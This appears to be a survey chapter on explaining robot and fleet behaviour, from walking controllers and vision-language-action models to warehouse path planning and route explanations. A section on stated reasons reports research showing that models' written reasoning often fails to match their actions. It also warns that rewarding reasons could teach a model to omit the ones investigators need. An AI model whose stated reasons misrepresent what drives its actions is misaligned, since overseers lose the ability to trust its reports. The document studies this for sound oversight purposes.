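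A robot can avoid collisions and still fail to reach its goal. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a shield eliminated a navigating robot's collisions but made it overcautious. The robot reached its goal more often once the shield also prevented it from going in loops.

In a fleet, whether one robot's action is safe depends on what the other robots do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RWARE, a simulated warehouse, with the rule that an empty robot must not keep blocking one that carries a requested shelf. If each robot has its own list of permitted actions, every combination of actions that the lists allow must be safe. Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by confining learning to one part of a conventional route planner.

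A shield's log can faithfully explain its interventions. If the shield stops a robot because another is two squares away, the log can record the rule that caused the stop. The shield cannot explain why the policy chose one permitted aisle over another, because it treats the policy as a black box. It can also mislead an engineer about why a robot acted as it did. If the shield makes a robot brake for no visible reason, a saliency map of the network will highlight something that had nothing to do with the stop. The log therefore has to record both the action the policy chose and the one the robot carried out.

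## Robot controllers and robots that state their reasons

A shield's log can record that a robot braked, because braking is a named action. A walking robot's policy sets an angle for each joint many times a second instead of choosing between named actions, so a supervisor who asks why the robot fell on the stairs will learn little from a list of joint angles.

### Twelve joint angles, a hundred times a second

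Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, describe Rapid Motor Adaptation, a controller for a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. Its policy sets a target angle for each of 12 joints 100 times a second, so a fall that takes two seconds contains 2,400 targets. A fixed formula then converts each target into a torque, the turning force of the motor:

torque = 55 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.8 × joint speed

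Suppose the target is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) ahead of the knee, and the knee is moving towards it at 2 radians per second. The torque is then 5.5 − 1.6 = 3.9 newton metres. If a stair blocks the leg and the knee stops, the same target produces a torque of 5.5 newton metres. So the movement depends on what the leg meets as well as on the policy's action.

Many explanation methods don't suit such actions. A contrastive question needs a foil, an alternative that the person expected, but nobody expected a knee target of 0.58 instead of 0.62. The supervisor may have expected the robot to lift its foot higher, which many different sequences of targets could achieve. Reward decomposition compares the Q-values of a few listed actions, but the angles in a continuous range can't be listed.

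The latest observation also explains less than it does in most games. A robot without cameras may have its joints in the same position just before it steps on flat ground and just before it hits a stair, so the policy has to use recent history to tell the two apart. RMA uses the last half second, or 50 steps of 42 numbers each. A saliency map or a list of Shapley values would have to cover all 2,100 inputs, most of them joint angles and speeds.

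### Eight numbers without labels

Engineers can't know exactly how slippery a real floor will be or how much a robot will carry. They therefore vary such conditions at random in the simulator, and the policy has to work out from the robot's movements which conditions it is in. RMA learns to do this in two stages:

1. In simulation, one network receives 17 numbers that describe the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. It compresses them into eight numbers, which the policy receives along with the sensor readings. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
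2. A real robot can't measure those 17 conditions. A third network, the *adaptation module*, therefore learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of readings and actions.

The second stage minimises |ẑ − z|², where z is the list of eight numbers from the simulator and ẑ is the module's estimate. On the real robot, the module updates ẑ ten times a second.

Training shapes the eight numbers only to help the policy earn its reward, and nobody assigns them a meaning. A heavy load and weak motors, for example, might both make a leg lag behind its target, and if the same correction works for both, the eight numbers don't have to distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the estimate only has to produce the right action, not be physically correct. In simulated tests, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% for a policy that received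 the true conditions. A version that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly would be much easier to interpret, but it succeeded in only 56.5%.

To see what the estimate tracked, the researchers put plastic on the robot's feet and had it walk over an oily plastic sheet. It crossed in 90% of runs. They plotted two of the eight numbers for one run. Both changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after it recovered its rhythm. The researchers took this as a sign that the module had detected the slippery surface.

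That reading is plausible, but the module's inputs are the robot's own movements, so almost anything that disturbs those movements might shift the same two numbers. Switching the module off made the robot much worse at several tasks, so the estimate as a whole matters. To establish that these two numbers represent slipperiness, an engineer would have to check that mud or a heavy load doesn't shift them in the same way, then change them while the robot is on a dry floor and see whether it walks as if on oil.

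Hidden estimates may also fail to distinguish conditions that an investigator wants to separate. *BarlowWalk* (2025) describes another walking controller, whose hidden features for climbing a slope closely resembled those for climbing stairs. After a fall, an investigator might not be able to tell from such features whether the network had detected a slope or stairs.

Other controllers estimate quantities that people can read. The controller in *START* (2025) uses depth images and body sensors to build a height map of the nearby ground, then gives the map to the policy as an input. *GM-Loco* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose network estimates the stiffness of loose ground from body sensors alone. An investigator could compare either estimate with the actual ground. But the policy in *START* also receives an unlabelled list of numbers, so the map can't explain everything the policy does.

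### What a fall investigation could recover

A more recent controller keeps its estimate hidden but makes it easier to read. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAQ, which lets two-legged and four-legged robots climb stairs without cameras. On the humanoid robot, its network receives 50 numbers from the body 50 times a second and updates a memory. During training, an extra network called a decoder reconstructs the robot's speed and the heights of 54 points on the nearby ground from that memory. The policy never uses the decoder's output, so engineers can remove the decoder after training or keep it as a diagnostic tool.

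The researchers decoded the memory of a simulated robot as it walked into a staircase with a slope of about 17 degrees. When the left foot hit the first step, the decoded slope rose to only 10 degrees, and the decoded ground still looked nearly flat. The right foot then struck the stairs several times. After 0.42 seconds, the decoded slope had overshot to more than 28 degrees. It moved back towards the true value once the left foot stood on the first step, a second after the first contact.

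Linear probes fitted to the last layer before the output recovered similar information. For the slope, the probes scored 0.66 against the true value and 0.93 against the decoder's estimate, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. An investigator can therefore use the probes to recover the network's mistaken estimates as well as its correct ones.

Suppose a robot falls 0.42 seconds after its foot hits a stair. If an engineer has a log of all 50 inputs at every time step, they can rerun the network, recreate its memory and decode it. The decoded memory may contain an estimated slope of 28 degrees, although the stairs rise at 17. The overestimate could have made the robot lift its foot too high, but the decoded slope doesn't prove that it did. To test this, the engineer would have to recreate the fall in a simulator, correct the slope in the network's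 memory, and see whether the robot stays up.

The decoder can't show exactly where the network placed the edge of a step, because it smooths sharp edges into slopes. If the robot fell at the first contact, its memory would contain no stairs, and its lack of a camera would explain the fall. The decoder's predictions can also mislead. When the researchers fed them back into the network for one simulated second after the first contact, the robot's predicted pose became unstable. They warn that this does not forecast a fall, because small errors accumulate over the 50 time steps.

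Making the memory readable did not weaken the controller. SWAQ reached terrain about 15% higher on the researchers' difficulty scale than the best competing controller without terrain sensors, and its performance fell when the researchers removed the reconstruction task from training. RMA's tests used direct physical estimates to control the robot, so every error in them affected its steps, whereas SWAQ's decoder only shapes what the memory retains.

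### Looking for "slow" inside a robot arm's network

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into movements. Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. Some developers then refine it with reinforcement learning. Because the network has learned from language, it may contain concepts that people have words for, even if it outputs only movements.

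Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for such concepts in single units. Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers wᵢ to the layer's output, multiplied by the unit's activation fᵢ:

output = Σ fᵢwᵢ

The researchers translated each wᵢ into the words it makes more probable. They selected groups of 10 or 20 units whose words suggested "fast" or "slow", and fixed their activations at a chosen value. Raising an activation from 0.5 to 10, for example, makes that unit contribute 20 times as much.

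In simulation, the "fast" groups of units made a robot arm move about 28% further on average than the "slow" groups did. On a physical arm, the "low" units produced the lowest path for a toy penguin, and the "slow" units produced the slowest predicted movements for a toy seal. The "high" and "fast" units made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the software calculated what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show whether a slowed arm would still deliver the seal. The researchers warn that one group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

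### A task replayed in the wrong place

A model that represents the concept "slow" may still not represent the object it is picking up. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them while the model processed a different scene and instruction. If the activations represented "pick up the soup", the arm should look for soup in the new scene. If they represented a path, the arm should repeat its movement from the first task.

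| Model | Movement closer to task A than to task B | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

The middle column leaves out steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally. These made up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so the high figure for X-VLA covers only the other 40% of its steps.

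The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical arm. It carried out the inserted task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the inserted activations. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and either picked up whatever was there or closed its gripper on nothing.

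The inserted activations therefore contained a path to a place. But without them the arm went to the moved object, so the complete model does use the object's position. An explanation based only on these late layers would give a path as the reason for the movement, because the network turns "soup" into that path in earlier layers.

A network can encode an instruction that has little effect on what it does. In every model that took instructions, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials, evidently because it was acting on the scene instead of the instruction.

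Sparse autoencoders can also mislead by producing reconstructions that seem accurate but omit information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced some of π0.5's activations with reconstructions averaged over the 50 positions that the network uses for a sequence of actions. The reconstructions captured more than 95% of the variation, but the task success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

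### Reasons written before the movement

Engineers can train a robot to write down its reasons instead of searching the network for them. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), by Zawalski and colleagues, introduced *embodied chain-of-thought*, in which a model writes a plan, the current sub-task, the next motion and relevant visual details before it outputs a movement. The model is trained on existing recordings of robots, to which other models have added written reasoning. This reasoning therefore doesn't record why the human operators moved the robots as they did. Writing the text before acting also slows control.

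A person can also edit a robot's written reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zawalski and colleagues rewrote the reasoning once per attempt based on human feedback, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also combines written reasoning with robot control.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model from Nvidia that writes a short *chain of causation* and then plans a path. The model first learns from driving scenes that people and software have together labeled with decisions and their causes. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good reasoning, a good path, and agreement between the two.

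The car can still plan its path without using its written reasons. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that Alpamayo's path planner reads the network's internal record of the camera images, the car's recent motion and the instruction, as well as the reasoning. The text "slow down for the cyclist" and the path would look the same whether the planner used that sentence or responded only to the cyclist in the image.

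### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve performance. Written reasoning can help a model simply by giving it more computation, whatever the words say. Their condition for faithfulness, applied to the last statement before the action, is

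p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

Here o is what the robot observes, z is the reason it wrote, and do(z = z′) means replacing that reason with another, z′. The action a must then follow from z′ alone. If someone changes "keep in lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the image would have led it to do something else.

At the warehouse junction, suppose a robot writes "aisle A is blocked, so take B" and enters aisle B.

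| Change | If the written reason decides | If the yellow tape decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text as "aisle A is clear, so take A" | The robot enters A. | The robot still enters B. |
| Replace the text with gibberish | The choice becomes unreliable. | The robot still enters B. |
| Keep the text and move the tape to aisle A | The robot still enters B. | The robot enters A. |

A real robot may fall between the two columns, and it probably should for safety. A car that acted only on its written reasoning would hit a cyclist in its path if the reasoning didn't mention the cyclist.

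In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of two models and got opposite results. In one scene, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left at a yellow arrow. Its generated reasoning was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text about the yellow arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop, and its average distance from the recorded human path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

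They then built a program that detects doubtful reasoning as the model writes it and steers the model towards more accurate wording. On 300 difficult simulated drives, this reduced the collision rate from 15.33% to 10.67%. The driving model stayed the same, so the change in its text must have caused the improvement. Over all 888 drives, the collision rate fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

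The other model, DeepThinkVLA, controls a robot arm. With its own reasoning, it succeeded in 86% of 100 simulated trials. It succeeded in 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish, and 91% with no reasoning. The differences were not statistically significant. Removing the text changed about 19% of the gripper's commands, so the text did affect the movements, but not in a way that matched its meaning.

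The arm's movements often did not match the text it had just generated. When the text stated that the arm would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may not be real mismatches, because the researchers checked only the next ten steps and the arm may still have been on its way to the object. Such a delay is less likely to explain the movements in the opposite direction.

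Trinh and colleagues tested the same model and found that its reasoning strongly affected its success. When an instruction named the wrong objects, replacing the model's reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction raised success by 47.8 percentage points, although success stayed 38 points below normal. Reasoning that named the wrong objects lowered success by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct.

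The difference probably lies in the tasks. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot can tell which one to do only from the words, not from the image. Karnik and colleagues used a wider range of tasks and left the instruction intact. If the scene and the instruction are enough to identify the task, the model can ignore what it writes. One test on one set of tasks therefore can't show that a robot's stated reasons are faithful in general.

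The evidence for Alpamayo 1.5 is also mixed. In one scene, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the planned path did not change. This shows that the model can ignore its text, but a single scene can't show how often it does. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues trained some other driving models with written reasoning and some without, and found that planning could remain strong without it. That comparison can't show whether a particular model's path depends on its written reasoning, so *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* edits the text directly. It also removes important objects from the camera images to see whether the text and the path change together.

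Changing the image is a weaker test of faithfulness than changing the text. If a cyclist is added to the image and the car both writes "cyclist ahead" and brakes, the image may have caused the text and the braking separately. A mismatch between the text and the action is more informative, because a car that writes "yield" and doesn't slow down can't have acted on its stated reason.

Foutter and colleagues looked for such failures by using an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote an appropriate response in 16.9% of cases and planned one in 15.4%, but the two matched in only 4.6%. For the researchers' own planner, trained to give consistent reasons, the figure was 7.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five successes instead of three. None of the models had seen artificial images in training,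 so the low scores may partly reflect the unfamiliar pictures.

### Training a robot to give better reasons

Reinforcement learning can improve how a self-driving model drives without improving the reasoning it states. Foutter and colleagues used 200 examples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. The planned path often improved even when an annotator judged that the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

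The researchers therefore trained their own planner with an extra reward for consistency. A second model, Pinocchio, checks whether the scene description matches the image, whether each later statement follows from the one before, and whether the planned path fits the stated decision and its justification. On drives in Germany, 61.4% of examples passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only to follow the human path. The average path error was slightly larger with the consistency reward, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

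These figures measure how consistent Google's Gemini model rated the reasoning to be, and Gemini had also labelled Pinocchio's training examples. Its ratings agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check, so they are reasonable. But Foutter and colleagues concede that a planner could pass every check and still choose its path without using the reasoning text.

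Rewarding or penalising what a model writes may change only what it writes. A car trained to avoid giving reasons that look bad could learn to omit the ones that matter most in an accident investigation.

### A second model that tells the story

Most robots don't write anything, but a language model can describe their behaviour afterwards. The method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first distils the policy into a decision tree, using only recorded observations and actions. It then extracts a description of the behaviour from the tree and passes it to a language model, which explains it in ordinary language. This works for any policy whose behaviour engineers can record, and they only have to build the tree once.

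An explanation can be wrong because the tree differs from the policy or because the language model adds a reason that isn't in the tree. Suppose the tree matches the policy on 95% of the robot's turns and the language model describes 90% of the tree's decisions correctly. If the errors are independent, both steps are right only 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86% of the time, and the explanations could be just as fluent in the other 14%.

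If the warehouse robot's tree has no question about yellow tape, for example, the language model will probably give the queues as the reason for the turn. To test that reason, the engineer has to change the recorded share of queues, leave the tape where it is, and see whether the robot still turns into B. Rewriting the language model's sentence can't test it, because the policy never receives that sentence.

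## Why warehouse fleets and delivery vehicles take routes people do not expect

In the example so far, the robot at the junction has been almost alone in the warehouse. In a working fleet, it may share the floor with a hundred others and may drive away from its goal because of one that nobody at the junction can see. If central software planned the whole fleet's routes together, testing that one robot's inputs won't reveal the reason.

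*Multi-agent path finding* is the task of planning routes for many robots at once so that none collide. In the usual version, the floor is a grid and time passes in steps. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring square or waits. Two robots may not stand on the same square, and two neighbouring robots may not swap squares, because they would have to drive through each other. In a warehouse, each robot receives a new task as soon as it finishes one, so the planning never ends, and engineers judge it by throughput.

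One robot's route cannot be fully explained on its own, because it depends on where the other robots are going. It can also depend on a jam that has not formed yet. Ten robots may be spread across the floor, but if their shortest routes all use the same cross-aisle fifteen steps from now, good software will already be holding some of them back. Future tasks also affect the route, since keeping an exit clear may help only when the next orders arrive.

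### Two robots and a dead end

*Prioritised planning* is a simple and fast way to plan such routes. The software puts the robots in order. The first robot gets the shortest route to its goal, as if it were alone. Each later robot gets the shortest route that avoids all the robots before it.

A bad planning order can leave a robot with no route. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a drawing of two robots at a narrow aisle. Suppose a dead-end aisle is one robot wide and three squares long, with square 1 at the closed end and square 3 at the mouth. Squares 4 and 5 are on the open floor outside. The inner robot is on square 1 and has to reach square 5, while the outer robot is on square 4 and has to reach square 1.

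If the inner robot plans first, the two routes are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner robot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Outer robot | 4 | 4 | 4 | beside 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The outer robot waits, steps aside to a square farther from its goal, and needs 7 steps instead of 3. If the outer robot plans first, it heads straight into the aisle and the inner robot has no way out.

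A supervisor who watches only the outer robot sees it hesitate in front of an aisle. It hesitates because the inner robot needed square 4 at step 3, but this reason doesn't explain why the inner robot planned first.

### A policy that only sets the order

A fleet of 120 robots has more possible orders than a computer could ever try (the number has 199 digits). Zheng and colleagues, the MIT and Symbotic team behind the traffic system mentioned earlier, trained a network to choose the order and left the routes to a conventional planner. Their system works as follows:

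1. The software finds each robot's shortest route to its goals, ignoring the other robots. These routes are the network's only input.
2. The network picks robots one at a time until it has ranked the whole fleet. Each pick is a random draw from the network's probabilities, so it can produce several orders for the same situation.
3. The planner works out routes for the next 20 steps under each order. It keeps the order that gives short routes and leaves few robots without one.
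4. If some robots still have no route, a repair program makes robots wait wherever they would otherwise collide.
5. The fleet drives for five steps, and the procedure starts again.

Because the input shows where the robots' routes overlap, a jam can influence the order before anyone on the floor could see it.

The reward after each round of planning is

R = −(1/N) Σ (dᵢ + 1000cᵢ + 1000sᵢ)

where N is the number of robots and the sum runs over all of them. The distance term dᵢ is robot i's average distance from its goals after it has moved. The congestion term cᵢ is 1 if the robot's next five actions are all waits, and otherwise 0. The infeasibility term sᵢ is 1 if the planner found no route for the robot under the chosen order, and otherwise 0.

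In the dead-end aisle, if the inner robot plans first, the outer robot is 2 squares from its goal after five steps. If we ignore the inner robot's next task, the reward is −2/2 = −1. If the outer robot plans first, the two meet in the aisle and stop, 2 and 3 squares from their goals, and the inner robot has no route. The reward is −(2 + 3 + 1000)/2 = −502.5. If the order stays the same in the next round, both robots wait throughout, and the congestion term subtracts another 1,000.

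All the robots share this one reward, so training also has to work out which robot's rank made the difference.

### How much the learned order helps

Zheng and colleagues tested the system in simulation on two layouts. One resembles an Amazon fulfilment centre, and the other has the general shape of a Symbotic warehouse, with far more obstacles and narrow cross-aisles. The table gives the average number of tasks each robot finished in 800 steps, with 120 robots in the warehouse.

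| Method | Amazon layout | Symbotic layout |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 16.34 | 5.97 |
| Robot with the longest route first | 17.66 | 9.88 |
| Learned order | 22.69 | 10.74 |
| Best of five random orders | 21.74 | 8.21 |
| Best of five learned orders | 25.56 | 11.31 |
| WPPL, a competition-winning planner without learning | 23.59 | 10.05 |

With one order per round, learned orders raised throughput over random orders by 39% on the Amazon layout and 80% on the Symbotic one. The 25% average gain reported in the news is also over random orders. The best of five learned orders beat WPPL, a much stronger baseline, by 8% on the Amazon layout and 13% on the Symbotic one.

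Those gains are largest when the floor is crowded. With 80 robots on the Symbotic layout, a planner that searches through possible priorities finished 20.83 tasks per robot, more than the learned system's 18.38. When Zheng and colleagues let each method use its best fleet size and planning distance, the learned system's total throughput was 6% higher than the next best method's on the Amazon layout and 4% higher on the Symbotic layout. A warehouse that can choose how many robots to run may therefore gain much less than the table shows.

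### Robots that back out of a jam

To find out what the network had learned, Zheng and colleagues examined one simulated run with 100 robots on the Symbotic layout. They paused it at three moments, drew 100 priority orders from the network at each, and made *priority heat maps* by colouring every robot according to its average rank. Robots in crowded areas tended to rank high. With random orders, every robot had an average rank near the middle.

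They then planned the first 30 rounds with random orders, which let a jam build up, and switched to the learned orders. About 15 rounds later, the fleet began to finish more tasks. By round 100, the jam was much smaller than in the run that used random orders throughout.

The researchers drew two arrows for each robot, showing the direction of its shortest route and its actual move when the recovery began. Many robots at the edge of the jam were moving away from their goals. The researchers concluded that the network gives these robots a low rank, so they back off and free the robots deeper in, as in the two-robot case.

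The switch of planner is the strongest part of this evidence because it is an intervention. The fleet was already jammed when the source of the orders changed, and the jam then shrank. But this was a single run, and it doesn't show which feature of the learned orders cleared the jam. Switching to "longest route first" at the same moment would have shown whether any sensible order could clear it.

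Reading the heat maps and arrows by eye doesn't show whether robots in crowded areas rank high because of the crowd or because of their location. The network holds a separate list of learned numbers for every square of the floor, and jams tend to form at the same bottlenecks, so it could have learned to favour certain squares. People misread the Breakout agent's tunnels in a similar way. The learned system beat random orders on four altered versions of the Symbotic layout, so it can't depend entirely on the original arrangement of aisles. But that test measured throughput, not which robots ranked high. A more direct test would create the same jam in an unusual place and check whether the robots there still rank high.

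The arrows have a different weakness, because a conventional planner will move any low-ranked robot out of the way of a higher-ranked one, even if the ranks are random. The arrows would support the researchers' account only if robots at the edge backed away more often under learned orders than under random ones. An engineer could also take the order from the moment of recovery, move the edge robots to the front of that order, and rerun the planner from the same positions. If the inner robots got out just as quickly, the backing away wasn't what freed them.

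Zheng and colleagues also trained a version of the network that counted only the reward from the next round of planning. In a test with 80 robots, this version learned faster but ended with lower throughput. Counting later rewards therefore helps, which fits the idea that the network delays robots now to prevent a jam later. The comparison doesn't show how often robots back away, so they may do so just as often when only the next reward counts.

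The network's ranking may have a simpler explanation. On the Symbotic layout, removing the infeasibility penalty from the reward reduced throughput more than removing the congestion penalty did. Robots in the middle of a jam have the fewest possible routes, so planning them first may be the easiest way to avoid leaving a robot without one. Engineers already use a hand-written rule that ranks robots by how few routes they have. If the network's orders largely agreed with that rule, the rule would be a much shorter explanation than "managing congestion".

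### One question becomes two

When only the order is learned, "why did it go that way?" becomes two questions, one about the route and one about the order. An engineer can use the planner to answer the first exactly. The outer robot stepped aside because the inner robot, which ranked higher, was due on the outer robot's square at step 3. The engineer can also swap the two robots in the order, run the planner again and report that the inner robot would have had no route. This contrastive explanation comes from the same software that chose the route, so it doesn't need a surrogate that might behave differently.

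Answering the second question, why the inner robot ranked higher, still requires examining the network. The rerun shows a consequence of the rank over the next 20 steps, but training may have favoured that rank because of effects much later. An engineer would have to use the methods for opaque policies. The problem is smaller, though, because the network outputs a ranked list instead of thousands of separate moves, and the planner can compute the immediate effect of any change to that list.

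The repair program complicates this division. With 120 robots, the learned orders left at least one robot without a route in 60% of planning rounds on one layout and 97% on the other. The repair program then goes through the robots in random order and makes some of them wait. A robot may therefore stop because the repair program happened to process another robot first. A useful log would record the candidate orders, their scores and every wait the repair program added.

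Some warehouses may not need the network. "Longest route first" is a rule anyone can read, and 100 robots using it on the Symbotic layout finished 14.01 tasks per robot, compared with 13.29 using a single learned order. Results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance, and the best of five learned orders reached 15.38. On the Amazon layout, the rule did much worse than a single learned order, with 20.89 tasks per robot compared with 25.59.

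Other systems learn to choose each robot's individual moves. In *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network that chooses left, right, up, down or stay for each robot in turn, given the moves it has already chosen for others. In one version of the reward, a robot loses 0.3 for each step and 2 for a collision, and gains 5 for each pickup and each delivery. With 256 robots or more, rival learned methods achieved only 7% to 15% of this system's performance. The network had to imitate a conventional planner during training to cope with narrow aisles.

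If this network made the outer robot step aside, an engineer could not explain the move by pointing to a reserved square. The cause could be the robot's view of its surroundings, its memory of earlier steps or the moves chosen for other robots. The engineer could change one of these and run the network again, but the new route would not be guaranteed to make sense. Collisions only reduce the network's reward, whereas prioritised planning rules them out as long as the robots keep to their routes.

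Zheng and colleagues' comparison excluded policies that choose moves directly, because earlier ones had not consistently beaten conventional planners. Their results therefore don't show how much throughput, if any, a warehouse loses by not letting a learned policy choose moves directly.

### Which job the robot gets

A robot's route also depends on the job it receives, and a policy may assign that too. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), by Sengupta, Liu and colleagues at Amazon, studies such a policy in simulation. The policy decides which storage containers, called totes, go to human or robot workstations, where their contents are combined to free up space. The aim is to empty as many totes per hour as possible within limits such as the capacity of each kind of station.

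The software adjusts the penalty weight for each limit during training instead of fixing it in advance. It raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, while the policy is under the limit. If the weight for the human stations were 0.5, one more tote in their queues would cancel out the benefit of emptying an extra half a tote per hour.

These prices show which limits shape the policy. The price for robot-station capacity stayed at zero, so that limit would be a poor explanation for sending a tote to a person. The price for human-station capacity kept changing, and that limit clearly mattered. A policy trained without limits emptied 61.81 totes an hour instead of 20.52, but only by sending the human stations far more than they could handle. Like reward decomposition, this method keeps the competing aims separate. It explains how the policy balances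 them across the whole warehouse, but not why it sent a particular tote left.

### Pictures of a plan without collisions

After a collision like the one in Erith, a supervisor may care more about whether the robots will collide than about why they take their routes. A drawing of all the routes doesn't show this, because two lines may cross even if the robots pass the crossing at different times.

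*Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) therefore divides a plan into periods in which no two routes share a square, and draws one picture for each period. People can see at a glance that the lines in a picture don't cross. The dead-end aisle needs three pictures. In the first, the inner robot drives to the mouth while the outer one waits. In the second, the inner robot crosses square 4 while the outer one stands aside. In the third, the outer robot drives in.

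For an existing plan, the software can quickly find the smallest number of pictures by extending each period until two routes touch, then starting a new one. Finding a plan that needs only a few pictures is much harder. Almagor and Lahijanian proved that this problem is NP-complete even for two robots, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Plans that are easy to check can be slow. If five robots drive one behind another down a corridor of 20 squares, they need about 25 steps, but checking the plan takes about 25 pictures because each robot keeps entering a square that another has just left. If each robot waits until the one before it has finished, about five pictures are enough, but the trip takes about 100 steps.

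*Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) adapts a common planning method to look for plans that can be shown in a few pictures, with no routes crossing within a picture. The original method plans each robot's route separately and checks for collisions. When two robots would meet on a square, it tries two new plans, each banning a different one of the robots from that square at that moment. The adapted version also does this when two routes cross and the plan already needs too many pictures. The fastest variant took about as long as the original method and produced plans that needed far fewer pictures, although it may miss a solution that exists.

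These pictures show that the robots will not collide, but they don't explain why any robot takes its route. The adapted planner also adds a new cause of odd routes, since a robot may take a detour only to keep two lines in a picture from crossing, so that the plan is easier to check.

### Why not the other road?

In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni let the user draw the route they expected, then look for the smallest change to the map that would make it the best one. Finding costs that make a given route the best is called *inverse optimisation* because it reverses ordinary planning, which starts with the costs and finds the best route.

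The test map is a campus where each metre of a robot's route adds a penalty of 1 on flat ground and 8 on stairs. Suppose the planner chooses a flat 90-metre route, which has a total penalty of 90. The user expected a 40-metre route with 10 metres of stairs, which has a penalty of 30 + 80 = 110. If the stairs were flat ground, the user's route would have a penalty of 40 and the planner would choose it. The explanation is therefore "because of these stairs".

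The faster of the two methods first finds the fewest changes to the terrain that would make the user's route at least as good as the planner's. If a third route is now better than both, the method adds that route to the comparison and tries again. It stops when the user's route is the best or when no change to the terrain can make it so. There may be more than one smallest set of changes.

*Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) applied the idea to streets in central London. Its software can lift a speed limit, clear congestion, reopen a closed road or allow traffic both ways. For one route, its explanation was that Endell Street was closed and Long Acre was one-way.

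Users can also ask why the route avoids a certain place. This is harder to answer because many routes pass through that place. In one case, an answer based on the shortest of these needed 11 changes to the map. After trying other routes for 20 seconds, the software found an answer that needed four. One of the four changes was closing the Strand to traffic, so part of the explanation was that the Strand was open. This is correct, because closing the Strand would have removed a better route, but few drivers would accept it as a reason.

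This approach suits a planner that adds up known costs. It can't explain the outer robot's sidestep, because the aisle is already the shortest way and the obstacle is another robot, so no change to the floor would help. A learned policy also may not add up such costs, so an explanation of why a road is slower may have little to do with why the policy avoided it.

### A delivery round, stop by stop

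A delivery route depends on the order of the stops as well as the roads between them. The simplest version of this ordering problem is the *travelling salesman problem*, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Real delivery rounds add limits such as opening hours and the capacity of the van. Reinforcement learning can train a network to choose the stops one at a time, with the length of the finished trip as a penalty.

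*RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) explains one leg of a van's route by comparing it with an alternative. The user asks why the van went from B to C instead of to D. The software keeps the route up to B, makes D the next stop, and has a solver plan the rest as well as possible.

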